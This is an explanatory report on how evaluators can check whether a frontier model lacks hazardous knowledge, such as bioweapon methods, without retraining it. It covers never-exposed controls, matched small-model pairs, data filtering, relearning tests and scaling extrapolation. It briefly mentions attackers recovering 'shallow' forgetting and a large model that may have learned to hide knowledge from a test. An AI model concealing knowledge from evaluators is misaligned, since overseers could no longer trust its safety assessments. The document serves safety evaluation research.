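# Substitutes for retraining a frontier model without the data in question: small twins, checkpoint restarts and sharded training

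## What a never-exposed control shows, and what can replace it

Large language models learn from large collections of text, and a small part of that text contains knowledge that developers would rather their models lacked, such as working methods for making biological weapons. Developers and outside evaluators therefore search a model for such knowledge before its release. They question it, try to get around its refusals, inspect its internal activity, and sometimes train it a little further to see whether the knowledge appears. When they find nothing, they have to decide whether the model lacks the knowledge or the search missed it.

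A test may miss knowledge that a model still has. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 works on keeping knowledge out of models or removing it afterwards, and warned that attackers can recover content that a model seems to have forgotten. They call such forgetting "shallow" because the unmodified model fails the test, but a small change to its weights brings the knowledge back.

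Evaluators could settle most of the doubt by comparing the model with a never-exposed control, a second model built by the same procedure from the same text minus the documents in question (the target data). If the two models behave alike under every test, including further training, the target data left nothing behind for the search to find. Any difference in behavior means the data did leave something behind, even if the first search missed it. Hardly anyone can afford such a control for the largest models, so researchers use cheaper stand-ins, most of them much smaller than the model they want to know about.

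### Training in brief

A language model is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions or more. Developers split text into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The loss measures how bad the predictions are. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. After each batch of text, the training algorithm shifts every parameter slightly to lower the loss.

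Pretraining is only the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants, among other things. The pretraining loss does not depend on this stage, so two models can match after pretraining and still differ in what they can do. In Kaplan's data, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. A control therefore has to go through the later stages too, or the evaluators have to compare both models as they stood before those stages.

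During training, developers save copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints. Training can resume from a checkpoint, ideally with the optimizer state as well (the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter). Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller and narrower set of text. In a relearning test, evaluators fine-tune the model on the suspect subject and measure how quickly the knowledge appears. It should appear faster in a model that already holds it somewhere in its weights than in one trained on it for the first time.

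### Why retraining is the reference

The formal version of this comparison comes from machine unlearning, the study of how to remove the effect of some training data from a finished model. Write S for the whole training set, T for the target data and A for the training procedure. A has chance in it, because the starting weights and the order of the batches are random, so A(S) stands for a distribution of possible models, of which any actual model is one draw. An unlearning algorithm U takes a trained model and tries to remove T. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, give the standard definition of exact unlearning:

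U(A(S), T) has the same distribution as A(S ∖ T)

where S ∖ T is the training set without the target data. The right-hand side is the never-exposed control. Retraining from scratch meets the definition trivially, and every other method has to match what retraining would have produced.

A looser definition lets the results of unlearning and retraining differ by a margin set by ε and δ. For every set O of possible models, the probability that the unlearning algorithm U produces a model in O must be at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus δ, and the same must hold with U and retraining swapped. Exact unlearning is the case where ε and δ are both zero. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues write in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* that the only known exact solutions for neural networks involve retraining either the whole model or, if it is a mixture of separately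 trained models, only the members that saw the deleted data.

The control is a distribution, so a single retrained copy gives only a rough estimate of it. Two controls that differ only in their random seed will score slightly differently on a test of chemistry questions, and a gap between the model under study and one control means little unless it exceeds that variation.

The control's score need not be zero, or even low. Many unlearning methods raise a model's loss on the examples it should forget, but they should stop at the loss a never-exposed model would have had, and going past that point is as much of an error as stopping too soon. Nobody knows that loss without training such a model, a difficulty Georgiev and colleagues call "missing targets".

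Zhao and colleagues show how high the right number can be. They worked with image classifiers, where each training example can get a memorization score:

mem(i) = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i)

They sorted the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, by this score and made sets of 3,000 images to forget, from the least memorized to the most. For the least memorized set, the original model, with nothing removed, was already close to the retrained one, because the remaining images taught retrained models enough to label the missing ones correctly. For the most memorized set, the original model was a very poor match. In a language model, the least memorized images would correspond to a fact that specialist papers state and general textbooks imply, so withholding the papers may change little. The most memorized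 images would correspond to a laboratory procedure that exists in one obscure report, and withholding that report may change nearly everything.

The control also helps interpret tests that disturb the model. Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier and applied four methods, including retraining, to remove what it had learned from the altered images of one class. They then changed the weights slightly to see how much accuracy on that class they could recover. After these changes, the models treated with gradient ascent and a method based on influence functions differed clearly from the retrained model, while the fine-tuned model stayed close to it. Any model given hints can be expected to recover some accuracy, and only the retrained model could show what level of recovery was excessive.

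All this leads to the quantity that an evaluator of a large model would like to have. Let A_L be the training procedure at frontier size and k a knowledge score, for instance the share of correct answers on an unpublished test, or the number of correct answers after a fixed amount of fine-tuning. The quantity is

Δ = E[k(A_L(S))] − E[k(A_L(S ∖ T))]

where E is the average over random seeds. It is the memorization score again, with a whole body of documents in place of one image and a frontier model in place of a small classifier.

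Usually the evaluator can measure only one of the two terms. If the developer trained on everything, the evaluator can measure the first term but has no never-exposed control. If the developer filtered out the target data, the evaluator has a model that is supposed to be never-exposed but lacks its exposed twin, which would show whether the filtering made any difference and whether the test could have detected the knowledge at all.

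Δ depends heavily on the choice of k. If a model and its control both scored 27 percent on a four-choice test, where guessing gives 25, that would suggest the target data had added nothing. But if evaluators then fine-tuned both, the model might reach 60 percent after 50 steps while the control needed 500. Δ would be zero when measured by the initial test score but large when measured by relearning speed. This is why Zhang and colleagues argue for judging forgetting by how readily a model relearns as well as by its current performance.

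### The size of a second run

Researchers measure training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, single additions or multiplications of the kind that AI chips perform. A simple formula gives the amount for pretraining:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Processing one token takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more, for a total of about six. Many current models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for these N counts only the active ones. Reinforcement learning takes additional compute, which the formula leaves out.

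The worked examples below all use a reference run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about the compute needed to train a model with 1.2 trillion active parameters on 70 trillion tokens, or one with 2 trillion parameters on 42 trillion tokens.

That size may be low for a frontier model in late 2026. It matches xAI's Grok 4, which at about 5 × 10^26 is the largest training run with a figure in the key findings of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and Epoch estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A run on that trend would now be nearly ten times larger.

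In the newest disclosure, by contrast, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, Radar Digital reports from Kaplan's article. A LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), adds that this figure includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov, a participant in the discussion, reads "most" as allowing Anthropic's largest models to exceed that figure. Guessing from outside the company, he assumes 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0 and about 1.5 × 10^27 for a larger run that Anthropic has postponed until January 2027.

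Better numbers are hard to find. Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, warns that the indirect estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. With a 30-fold error, a listed 5 × 10^26 could mean anything from under 2 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^28. Where a developer publishes too little to count parameters and tokens, Epoch AI has inferred the compute of language models from their benchmark scores, a method that will overstate the compute of any company with unusually efficient algorithms. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that nearly all the leading models of the past year have no estimate at all. The reference run is best treated as a round number within a wide range. It is at least five times what most of this year's Claude models needed and perhaps a third of what the next large run will use. Compute costs scale in proportion,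 so a reader who prefers another figure can multiply or divide.

An outside evaluator cannot realistically do a second training run of this size. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and training usually achieves less than half of that. At 40 percent of peak, a cluster of 1,000 such chips, large for a university or a public institute, would take about 40 years to complete the run. The evaluator would also need the training text and code, which the developer keeps secret.

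A leading developer could train a never-exposed control. Epoch AI estimates that one site Amazon built for Anthropic, at New Carlisle in Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 chips. On the same assumptions, that site would finish the reference run in about three weeks. The bill would also be plausible for a company that, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Developers are put off because the control would take chips from other work. Published figures for training compute cover only the final run, as Epoch AI notes, and the experiments that lead up to it need the same chips. The control would not give the company a new product, because at best it would match a model the company already has, minus whatever that model learned from the excluded data.

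One control would not be enough, either. A developer worried about biology, chemistry and computer intrusion needs three, one for each subject. It could instead train a single control without any of the three, but that would not show which body of documents made the difference. Repeating the runs with other random seeds multiplies the number of controls again. Waiting a year makes the retraining relatively cheaper, since on a trend of fivefold annual growth last year's model is a fifth the size of this year's. But by then the developer has usually replaced the model, and the finding comes too late to affect its release.

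### Three inferences from small models to large ones

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1.4 million times less than the reference run, so researchers can train dozens of small models, both with and without the data in question. The difficulty lies in using them to draw conclusions about the large model. People do this in at least three ways, which are easy to confuse because each starts from a small model that lacks some knowledge. The three are labeled A, B and C below, and all the examples are invented.

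Inference A is that withholding the data will leave the large model without the knowledge because it did so for the small one. For example, a developer trains two models of 1 billion parameters on the same general text, but adds 20,000 papers on a family of marine toxins to the training data of only one. On a four-choice test, the exposed model scores 41 percent and the other scores 26 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The developer then leaves the same papers out of its frontier run and tells a regulator that the frontier model also lacks knowledge of these toxins.

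The argument has real force, since a model cannot memorize a document it was never trained on. But the large model was trained on far more general chemistry than the small one and may combine it better, so it may reach some of the answers without the document, much as the retrained classifiers in the work of Zhao and colleagues labeled images that they had not been trained on. It may also learn more from the few passages that the filter missed. So A depends on how much of the knowledge can be inferred from the remaining data, and on whether a larger model infers more of it.

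Inference B is that if a small model was trained on the data and did not learn it, the large model did not learn it either. For example, an evaluator might train a 1-billion-parameter model on a broad collection of web text that includes thirty forum posts about a flaw in one make of industrial valve controller. The model produces nonsense when asked about the flaw, so the evaluator concludes that a frontier model trained on the same posts learned nothing about it.

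Argument B has no control, because both models were trained on the target data. It concerns only how much of its training data a model of a given size retains. On its face B is the weakest of the three arguments, because a model with a thousand times more parameters has more room for rare facts, and the small model may fail only because of its size. The sentence "small models do not know this" in a safety report can support either A or B, so a reader has to find out whether those small models had the documents in their training text.

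Inference C is about a test rather than a body of knowledge: because the test can tell exposed small models from unexposed ones, a negative result on the large model is informative. For example, an evaluator trains twenty small models with a set of documents and twenty without, then runs a relearning test on all forty without knowing which is which. The test classifies 19 of each twenty correctly, then comes out negative on the frontier model.

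How much weight the negative result deserves depends on whether the test's miss rate is the same at frontier size as among the small models. Suppose the evaluator initially put the probability that the frontier model had the knowledge at 50 percent. If the test misses 5 percent of exposed models at frontier size, as it did among the small ones, the negative result lowers that probability to 5 percent. If it misses half of them, because a large model stores the knowledge in another form or has learned to hide it, the probability falls only to about 34 percent. Tests on the small models cannot show which miss rate applies.

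Unlike A and B, C does not require the small models to resemble the large model in what they know. The evaluator can plant invented facts in half of them, provided the test detects planted and real facts in the same way. The three inferences can also fail separately. If large models are better at retaining rare facts, B fails but A is unaffected, because a model cannot retain facts that were withheld from it. If large models are better at deduction, A becomes doubtful, but a good test may still detect the knowledge, however the model acquired it.

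### What the substitutes keep and what they change

The definition of exact unlearning holds the training procedure fixed, but Georgiev and colleagues observe that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. For their own measurements, they allow as a reference any distribution of "safe" models, meaning useful models that do not depend on the data to be forgotten. These may come from a different training algorithm or from an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models. This allows controls that take less compute, but if the reference differs from the model under study in anything besides the target data, the gap between them reflects those other differences too. Small pairs avoid this problem by changing both models alike, but their results must then be extrapolated to the larger model. The other substitutes mostly stay at or near full size, but give a less clean comparison.

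A matched pair of small models uses the frontier model's training procedure and data mix, except that one of the pair trains without the target data. Small models usually also train on fewer tokens. Researchers can train such pairs at several sizes with the same recipe, look for a trend, and extrapolate it to the frontier model's size.

Georgiev and colleagues try to predict the control's outputs without training it. They train models on many random subsets of the data, fit a formula that gives each training example a weight for its effect on a given output, and add up the weights of the examples that remain after the target data is removed. They then fine-tune the original model to match these predictions. They tested the method on image classifiers. For a frontier language model, training on many subsets would take more compute than training the control, so this method would also have to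 start from small models or cruder estimates of the examples' weights.

Restarting from a checkpoint saved before exposure keeps the model's size and all the earlier training the same. It changes the order of the data, because the target data has to come late enough that only the last stretch of training needs to be rerun without it. Sharded training splits the data into disjoint parts and trains a separate model on each, which keeps the total amount of data the same but changes the procedure. Any model whose shard lacks the target data is never-exposed, but it has also seen much less of everything else. Retraining only some of the weights without the target data keeps the size and most of the finished model the same, but it also changes the procedure. The other weights were trained while the target data was still in the training text, so unless the developer kept that data's influence out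 of them from the start, the result is not strictly a never-exposed model.

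## Training a small pair that differs only in the withheld data

Removing documents from a training set also changes the amount of text, the subjects it covers and the order in which the model is trained on it. Each of these changes can affect a test score, and most of the work in building a matched pair goes into ruling them out.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes one such project in detail. The team, mostly from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each on 500 billion tokens of English web text and then on 50 billion tokens in an annealing stage, the last part of pretraining, in which developers give extra weight to high-quality and specialist text. One model was trained on all of this data, and the others on versions from which the researchers had first filtered out material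 related to biological threats. They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on related but harmless biology.

### Marking and removing the target data

The developer first needs a definition of the target data that a computer can apply to hundreds of millions of documents. O'Brien and colleagues started from 24,453 scientific papers that WMDP-Bio's creators had collected on the test's subjects. They used a language model to extract technical terms from about 15,000 of these papers, then dropped the terms that occurred mostly in ordinary biology, leaving a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Their strong filter deletes every document that contains two or more terms on the list. It removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage and 9.36 percent in the annealing stage.

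They also built a less strict version of the filter, which deletes a flagged document only if a classifier flags it too. The classifier is a small model they had trained to tell target papers from other text. This two-step filter removed 4.96 percent of documents from the annealing text.

On labeled documents set aside for testing, the blocklist caught 98 percent of the target documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were targets. The strong filter deleted about 35 million of the roughly 410 million documents in the main training set, more than a thousand times the number of papers used to define the target. Even the two-step filter deleted a news item about oil prices during the Covid pandemic and an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short.

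Removing too much data can weaken abilities unrelated to the target, and a small pair may understate that loss. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large models that train for long enough benefit even from text that curators rate as poor, while the same text hurts models with little training compute. A filter could therefore weaken a frontier model even if it did no harm to a small one.

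Removing too little data is harder to detect. The usual sign is that the filtered model can answer questions whose answers it should have had no way to learn, but it may also have worked them out from other text. A developer can search the remaining text for those answers, although a search for exact wording will miss paraphrases. *Rewriting History* (2025), which gives a method for adding or removing the documents relevant to a given fact, found that removal consistently suppressed learning of the fact but did not always prevent it.

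A filter can also score well on labeled examples and fail in use. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tested six ways to flag text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions on what to flag, did best on their synthetic test documents. But when they added it as a second step after a smaller classifier, the model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on hazardous questions than the model trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. They discovered the failure only by training the models, which is a good reason to test a filter on a small pair before using it on a frontier run.

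Deleting whole documents is also a blunt method, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead.

### Filling the gap

Filtering makes the training set smaller. If the developer leaves it that way, the filtered model trains on fewer tokens and may do worse at everything for that reason alone.

A similar problem arises when data is added instead of withheld. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared bilingual models with 310 million parameters to English-only models in two ways. In one comparison, both models trained on English for 1,500 steps, so the bilingual model had twice as much training in total. In the other, both trained for 3,000 steps in total, so the bilingual model had half as much English. Builders of a filtered pair likewise have to choose between matching the amount of remaining text and matching the total amount of training, and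 they have mostly matched total training.

O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for slightly more than one pass through their data to match the total of 550 billion tokens. If the deleted documents were of average length, about 9 percent of the remaining text was repeated once. This repetition is mild, but it makes the filtered model fit some ordinary documents better than its twin does. A developer can check for this by comparing the two models' losses on the repeated documents.

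Chen and colleagues avoided the repetition by starting from a larger pool of text and drawing filtered and unfiltered sets with the same number of examples. If examples vary in length, the two sets can still differ in total tokens, so matching token counts is safer.

The subject of the replacement text also matters. If general web text replaces deleted biology papers, the filtered model reads less science overall and may do worse on all scientific questions. On a biology test, this would look the same as successful filtering. O'Brien and colleagues therefore replaced the documents that the two-step filter removed from the annealing data with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of science about the same.

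Text too close to the target can distort the scores in the other direction. In a separate experiment, O'Brien and colleagues mixed in papers that a language model had rewritten to be false, hoping to reduce the filtered models' knowledge further. Training on these papers often raised the scores instead. The researchers suspect that biology-like text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. So a few points of difference within a pair may come from the filler, and the only direct way to check is to train another filtered model with different filler.

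### Keeping the rest of the run the same

Both models need the same architecture, batch size, number of steps and learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights, and developers lower it toward the end of training. If a filtered run runs out of data before completing the full schedule, it ends while the learning rate is still too high, and its loss will be higher on every subject.

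The random seed and the order of the text should also match. The order is easy to change by accident, because deleting documents before shuffling puts nearly every remaining document in a new place. It is better to shuffle first and then put replacement text exactly where the target data was.

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 models of 124 million parameters, four for each of eight seeds, to test how far models drift apart when their training is almost identical. Models with the same seed were identical down to the last bit until step 200 of 9,536, when one row of text in a batch of 256 differed. By the end of training, their weights had moved apart by as much as 44 percent of the distance between models with different seeds, yet they computed nearly the same function. Blending the weights of two such models raised the loss only about 3 percent as much as blending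 models with different seeds. The distance between two sets of weights is therefore a poor measure of what the target data taught, and evaluators should compare what the models can do.

The inserted passage was 194 tokens long. Fifty steps later, the models that had seen it predicted it better than those that had not, for all eight seeds. By the end of training, the difference was no longer detectable. Variation between seeds would hide an effect that small, so studying it requires exact twins.

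An exact twin matters much less when the data in question includes thousands of documents. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, retrained the last stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with thousands of documents added. They found that an auditor would need 13 of these documents, each paired with a similar one left out of training, for an 80 percent chance of detecting that the model had trained on them, if the comparison model had the same seed and data order. Without that match, the auditor would need 14. A developer studying a large body of text would therefore do better to train several pairs of models with different seeds than to perfect the match within one pair. O'Brien and colleagues released only one model for each filter setting, so nobody knows how much their scores would vary with the seed.

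### Filtering the annealing stage too

In the *Deep Ignorance* models, half of the annealing text came from the web and 23 percent from scientific papers. Most of the rest was encyclopedia articles and collections of questions and instructions. O'Brien and colleagues included more science than usual so that the unfiltered model would do well on WMDP-Bio. The unfiltered model in such a pair has to learn the subject, because otherwise the comparison cannot show that filtering worked.

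Because of this concentration of science, filtering only the main stage would be a serious mistake. The blocklist flagged about 8 million documents in the annealing set as suspect. Without a filter there, the supposedly unexposed model would train on all of them at the end of training, with little later text that might overwrite them. The filtered model's score would then jump between the start and the end of annealing, so it is worth testing both models at both points. O'Brien and colleagues used some filter in both stages for every filtered model they trained to the end, so their results do not show how large the jump would be.

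### What the filtered models lacked

O'Brien and colleagues tried four combinations of the two filters. The table gives the scores in percent. Random guessing would score 25 percent on every test except LAMBADA, in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. MMLU is a general exam in 57 subjects.

| Filter in main stage | Filter in annealing stage | WMDP-Bio, robust multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | LAMBADA |
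|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 47.08 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 47.29 |
| Blocklist | Two-step | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 54.05 |
| Two-step | Two-step | 35.25 | 25.74 | 43.91 | 51.81 |
| Two-step | Blocklist | 36.75 | 25.19 | 43.16 | 48.86 |

Every filter lowered both WMDP-Bio scores by far more than it lowered the MMLU score. Smaller differences mean little, because the multiple-choice test has only 868 questions and the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.6 points. The ranking of the four filters could easily be due to chance. The LAMBADA scores vary by seven points although the test has nothing to do with biology, and the paper elsewhere gives the unfiltered model a score of 51.87 on it. The strong filter's 1.7-point drop on MMLU may be a real effect of deleting too much, or it may be partly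 noise of this kind.

The two WMDP-Bio tests give different estimates of how much knowledge the filtered models retain. The strongly filtered model kept more than half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing on the multiple-choice test, but none of it on the cloze test. The multiple-choice prompt includes all four answers, and the model picks one. The cloze prompt includes only the question, and the evaluators calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, correcting for length.

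A model given multiple-choice answers can often guess well without knowing the subject. On the full version of WMDP-Bio, always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent right. Three larger models given the answer choices but not the questions scored between 50 and 55 percent. O'Brien and colleagues made the robust version by dropping the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, but they kept questions that two of the three had guessed. Knowledge of ordinary biology also helps a model rule out wrong answers. Some of the filtered model's remaining 10 points above chance probably come from guessing and ordinary biology, not from knowledge that slipped through the filter.

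The cloze result has the opposite weakness, since a model with partial knowledge might score no better than chance on it. The format is harder for every model. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, scored 64.63 percent on the robust multiple-choice test and only 46.28 percent on the cloze test. So the cloze score does not prove complete ignorance, just as the multiple-choice score does not prove that much knowledge survived.

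O'Brien and colleagues checked another possible explanation, that the filtered model was less used to the exam format because the filter had removed so many exam-style documents. They trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on nearly 99,000 extra multiple-choice documents, after running the blocklist over them. Both models gained about two points on the robust test, and the gap stayed the same.

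The researchers also wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. They could still read and use technical biology, so their low scores on the other tests reflect missing facts rather than a general weakness in the subject. Filtering therefore offers little protection when a model can look up what it is missing. An open-book test is an easy way for an evaluator to show that a filter has not simply produced a worse model.

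### The relearning test

To test relearning, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the same 24,453 papers that had defined the target, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The test was severe because some of the papers were sources for questions in WMDP-Bio.

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This technique scrambles a finished model's internal activity when it processes text on a chosen subject. Before any fine-tuning, circuit breaking held scores down about as well as filtering did. During fine-tuning on the papers, the filtered models' scores stayed low for longer. They report that earlier methods of suppressing knowledge in finished models had failed within several hundred fine-tuning steps at most.

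They also fine-tuned the models on encyclopedia text unrelated to the target. The filtered models' scores did not change, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. This may be the more informative result. General encyclopedia text can hardly teach the answers to specialist questions, so whatever the circuit-broken model recovered must already have been in its weights.

These models had modest ability. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training at 550 billion tokens, once the unfiltered model had passed 50 percent on the full WMDP-Bio test. Other open models of similar size score well above 50 percent.

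The pairs that Chen and colleagues trained at Anthropic gave a similar but smaller result. At their preferred filter threshold, accuracy on hazardous WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent (±0.4 points each), which removed a third of the model's lead over guessing. They saw no significant drop in general knowledge, code or prose, though the results for mathematics were noisy. They describe the models' size only as "medium". They left fine-tuning for later work, so their results don't show whether the missing knowledge would come back easily.

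### Adding known text instead of removing it

In all these experiments, the researchers had to guess where the target data was. The other way to build a pair is to add text to one copy of a clean training set. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) did this with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. For each combination of model size and token count, there is a standard model trained on ordinary web text and a "perturbed" one trained on the same text plus book passages, biographies, chat logs and benchmark questions.

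They assigned each item at random to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times (smaller collections used fewer levels). To insert an item, they picked a training sequence, spliced the new text into a gap between two documents, and cut the sequence back to its original length, which left the order of the surrounding text almost unchanged. The additions made up 0.08 percent of the tokens in the smaller training set and 0.016 percent in the larger. They had first searched the web text for overlaps with the items and removed 7,540 matching documents, so that an item assigned to appear zero times was absent, at least word for word.

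Random assignment provides a second control within the perturbed model. If the model is better at predicting biographies it saw 16 times than biographies it never saw, the reason cannot be that the first group was easier, because the biographies were assigned to the groups at random. To check whether the different kinds of additions affected one another, the researchers trained three more 1-billion-parameter models, each with only one group of additions (copyright, privacy or benchmark material). Each behaved like the combined model on the material it was given. If that holds for other subjects, one pair can be used for many experiments at once.

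The design also shows how often a text must appear in training before a test can detect it. Wei and colleagues used token probabilities from the largest perturbed model to test whether it had trained on a given biography. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their best method scored 0.57 for biographies inserted once, 0.69 for those inserted four times, 0.90 for 16 times and 1.0 for 64 times. An evaluator who used this method and found nothing could rule out heavy repetition but not a single exposure.

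How evaluators ask the question also matters. The inserted chat logs came from people playing assigned characters under random usernames. The models did little better than chance when given a username and asked to pick the right character from ten, but when given the character, the best of them picked the right username 34 percent of the time for chats inserted 64 times. Wei and colleagues therefore treat all their measurements as lower bounds on what the models have memorized.

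### What removal and insertion can each prove

Removing documents from the training data tests the knowledge that people actually worry about, which is scattered through real text in many wordings. It can show whether a model still learns that knowledge from the remaining text, which a developer has to know before claiming that a frontier model lacks what its training data lacked (inference A). But the developer never knows exactly what was removed and what was left, or which of the millions of deleted documents made the difference.

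Insertion has the opposite strengths. The researchers know every added word and how often it appeared, so they can measure how often a test misses knowledge that is certainly there, as inference C requires. But nobody can deduce an invented person's birthday from general text, so insertion can't be used to study knowledge that a model could piece together. It also can't show whether a filter would find the real target documents. A developer who wants evidence that both the filter and the test work needs both kinds of pair.

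The study by Banaei and colleagues shows another difficulty with both designs. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which document in each pair to add. Each added document replaced other text, so the token count stayed the same. The existing public model served as the unexposed twin, so they had to train only one model. They then compared how well the two models predicted each document.

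On scientific papers that it had never seen, the model with the additions improved by 0.042 nats per token (the unit of the loss). It improved by only about 0.023 more on papers that it had seen, so most of the gain came from training on that kind of writing. Similarly, some of the difference between O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models may reflect general familiarity with the language of the field rather than the specific facts that the filter was meant to remove. Questions about papers that neither model saw would help separate the two effects.

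Banaei and colleagues also put both models through the full official post-training, including reinforcement learning, with the same data and seeds. Afterward, 89 percent of the average effect of having seen a document remained. An evaluator can still find the difference in the finished assistant, at least for a model of 1 billion parameters and text from its last stage of pretraining.

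## Repeating the pair at several sizes and extrapolating

A matched pair measures the effect of withholding the data at one model size. To claim that a frontier model also lacks the knowledge (inference A), a developer has to estimate the effect at a size where nobody has trained a pair. A developer with only one pair has to assume that the effect is the same at every size. If the developer trains pairs at five or six sizes, they can see whether the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens or narrows as the models grow, and can extend the trend toward the frontier.

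Neil Rathi and Alec Radford trained such a series for *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in, while preserving knowledge of biology, a closely related field. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Each was compute-optimal, meaning that they split its compute between parameters and tokens to minimize loss, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The training text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

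At each size they trained one model on the unfiltered text and others on filtered versions. The document filter deletes every document that a classifier marks as medical, while the two token filters act on individual tokens within documents. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens, but training ignores how well it predicts them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it. The choice between document and token filtering matters because medical text is widely scattered. Only about 23 percent of the documents contained no medical tokens, and about half of the tokens in the deleted documents were not medical.

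Rathi and Radford then measured each model's loss on medical research papers, after removing unrelated documents and tokens from them, and separately on papers in biology and in other fields. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers usually use aggregate test sets to measure the effect of scale. A large loss of skill in one small subject would hardly show in an aggregate.

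### Reading the slowdown off the unfiltered curve

A difference in loss is hard to interpret by itself, because few people know whether 0.3 nats of medical loss is a lot. Rathi and Radford convert it into compute. They plot the medical loss of the unfiltered models against their training compute, with both axes logarithmic, and join the points. For each filtered model, they find the place on this curve with the same medical loss and read off the compute. The effective compute slowdown is

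s = C_F / C_U

where C_F is the compute that went into the filtered model and C_U is the compute that an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss. Suppose unfiltered models reach a loss of 3.2 with 10^19 FLOP and 2.9 with 10^20, and a filtered model trained with 10^20 FLOP reaches only 3.2. An unfiltered model gets there with a tenth of the compute, so the slowdown is 10.

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal. Both kinds of filtering had a smaller effect in smaller models. The 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on filtered documents predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model of 330 million parameters. The one trained with token removal did about as well as an unfiltered model of 22 million.

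The figure of 7,000 is less reliable than the figure of 30. An unfiltered model of 22 million parameters would be smaller than any in the main series, so the comparison seems to depend on extending the unfiltered curve below its smallest model, unless the curve includes the 13-million-parameter model whose settings are listed in the appendix. Token filtering also directly affects the loss being measured. Training never rewarded the filtered models for predicting medical words, so they give those words a low probability whether or not they could use them. Rathi and Radford call loss a somewhat "privileged" measure for this reason.

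The slowdowns from token filtering and document filtering differed by a factor of more than 200, but exam scores differed only modestly, at least for models with 1.8 billion parameters. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, these models scored near chance with either kind of filter. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the models trained with token filtering did somewhat worse than the one trained with document filtering.

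### What the slowdowns would mean for a frontier model

The table applies both slowdowns to the reference run. The last column gives a compute-optimal unfiltered model that would have the same loss on the target subject.

| Filtered run | Slowdown | Unfiltered run with the same loss on the subject | Size of that unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, 4 × 10^20 FLOP | 30 | 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP | 330 million parameters |
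| 1.8 billion parameters, 4 × 10^20 FLOP | 7,000 | 5.7 × 10^16 FLOP | 22 million parameters |
| Reference run, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 30 | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 370 billion parameters |
| Reference run, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 7,000 | 7 × 10^22 FLOP | 24 billion parameters |

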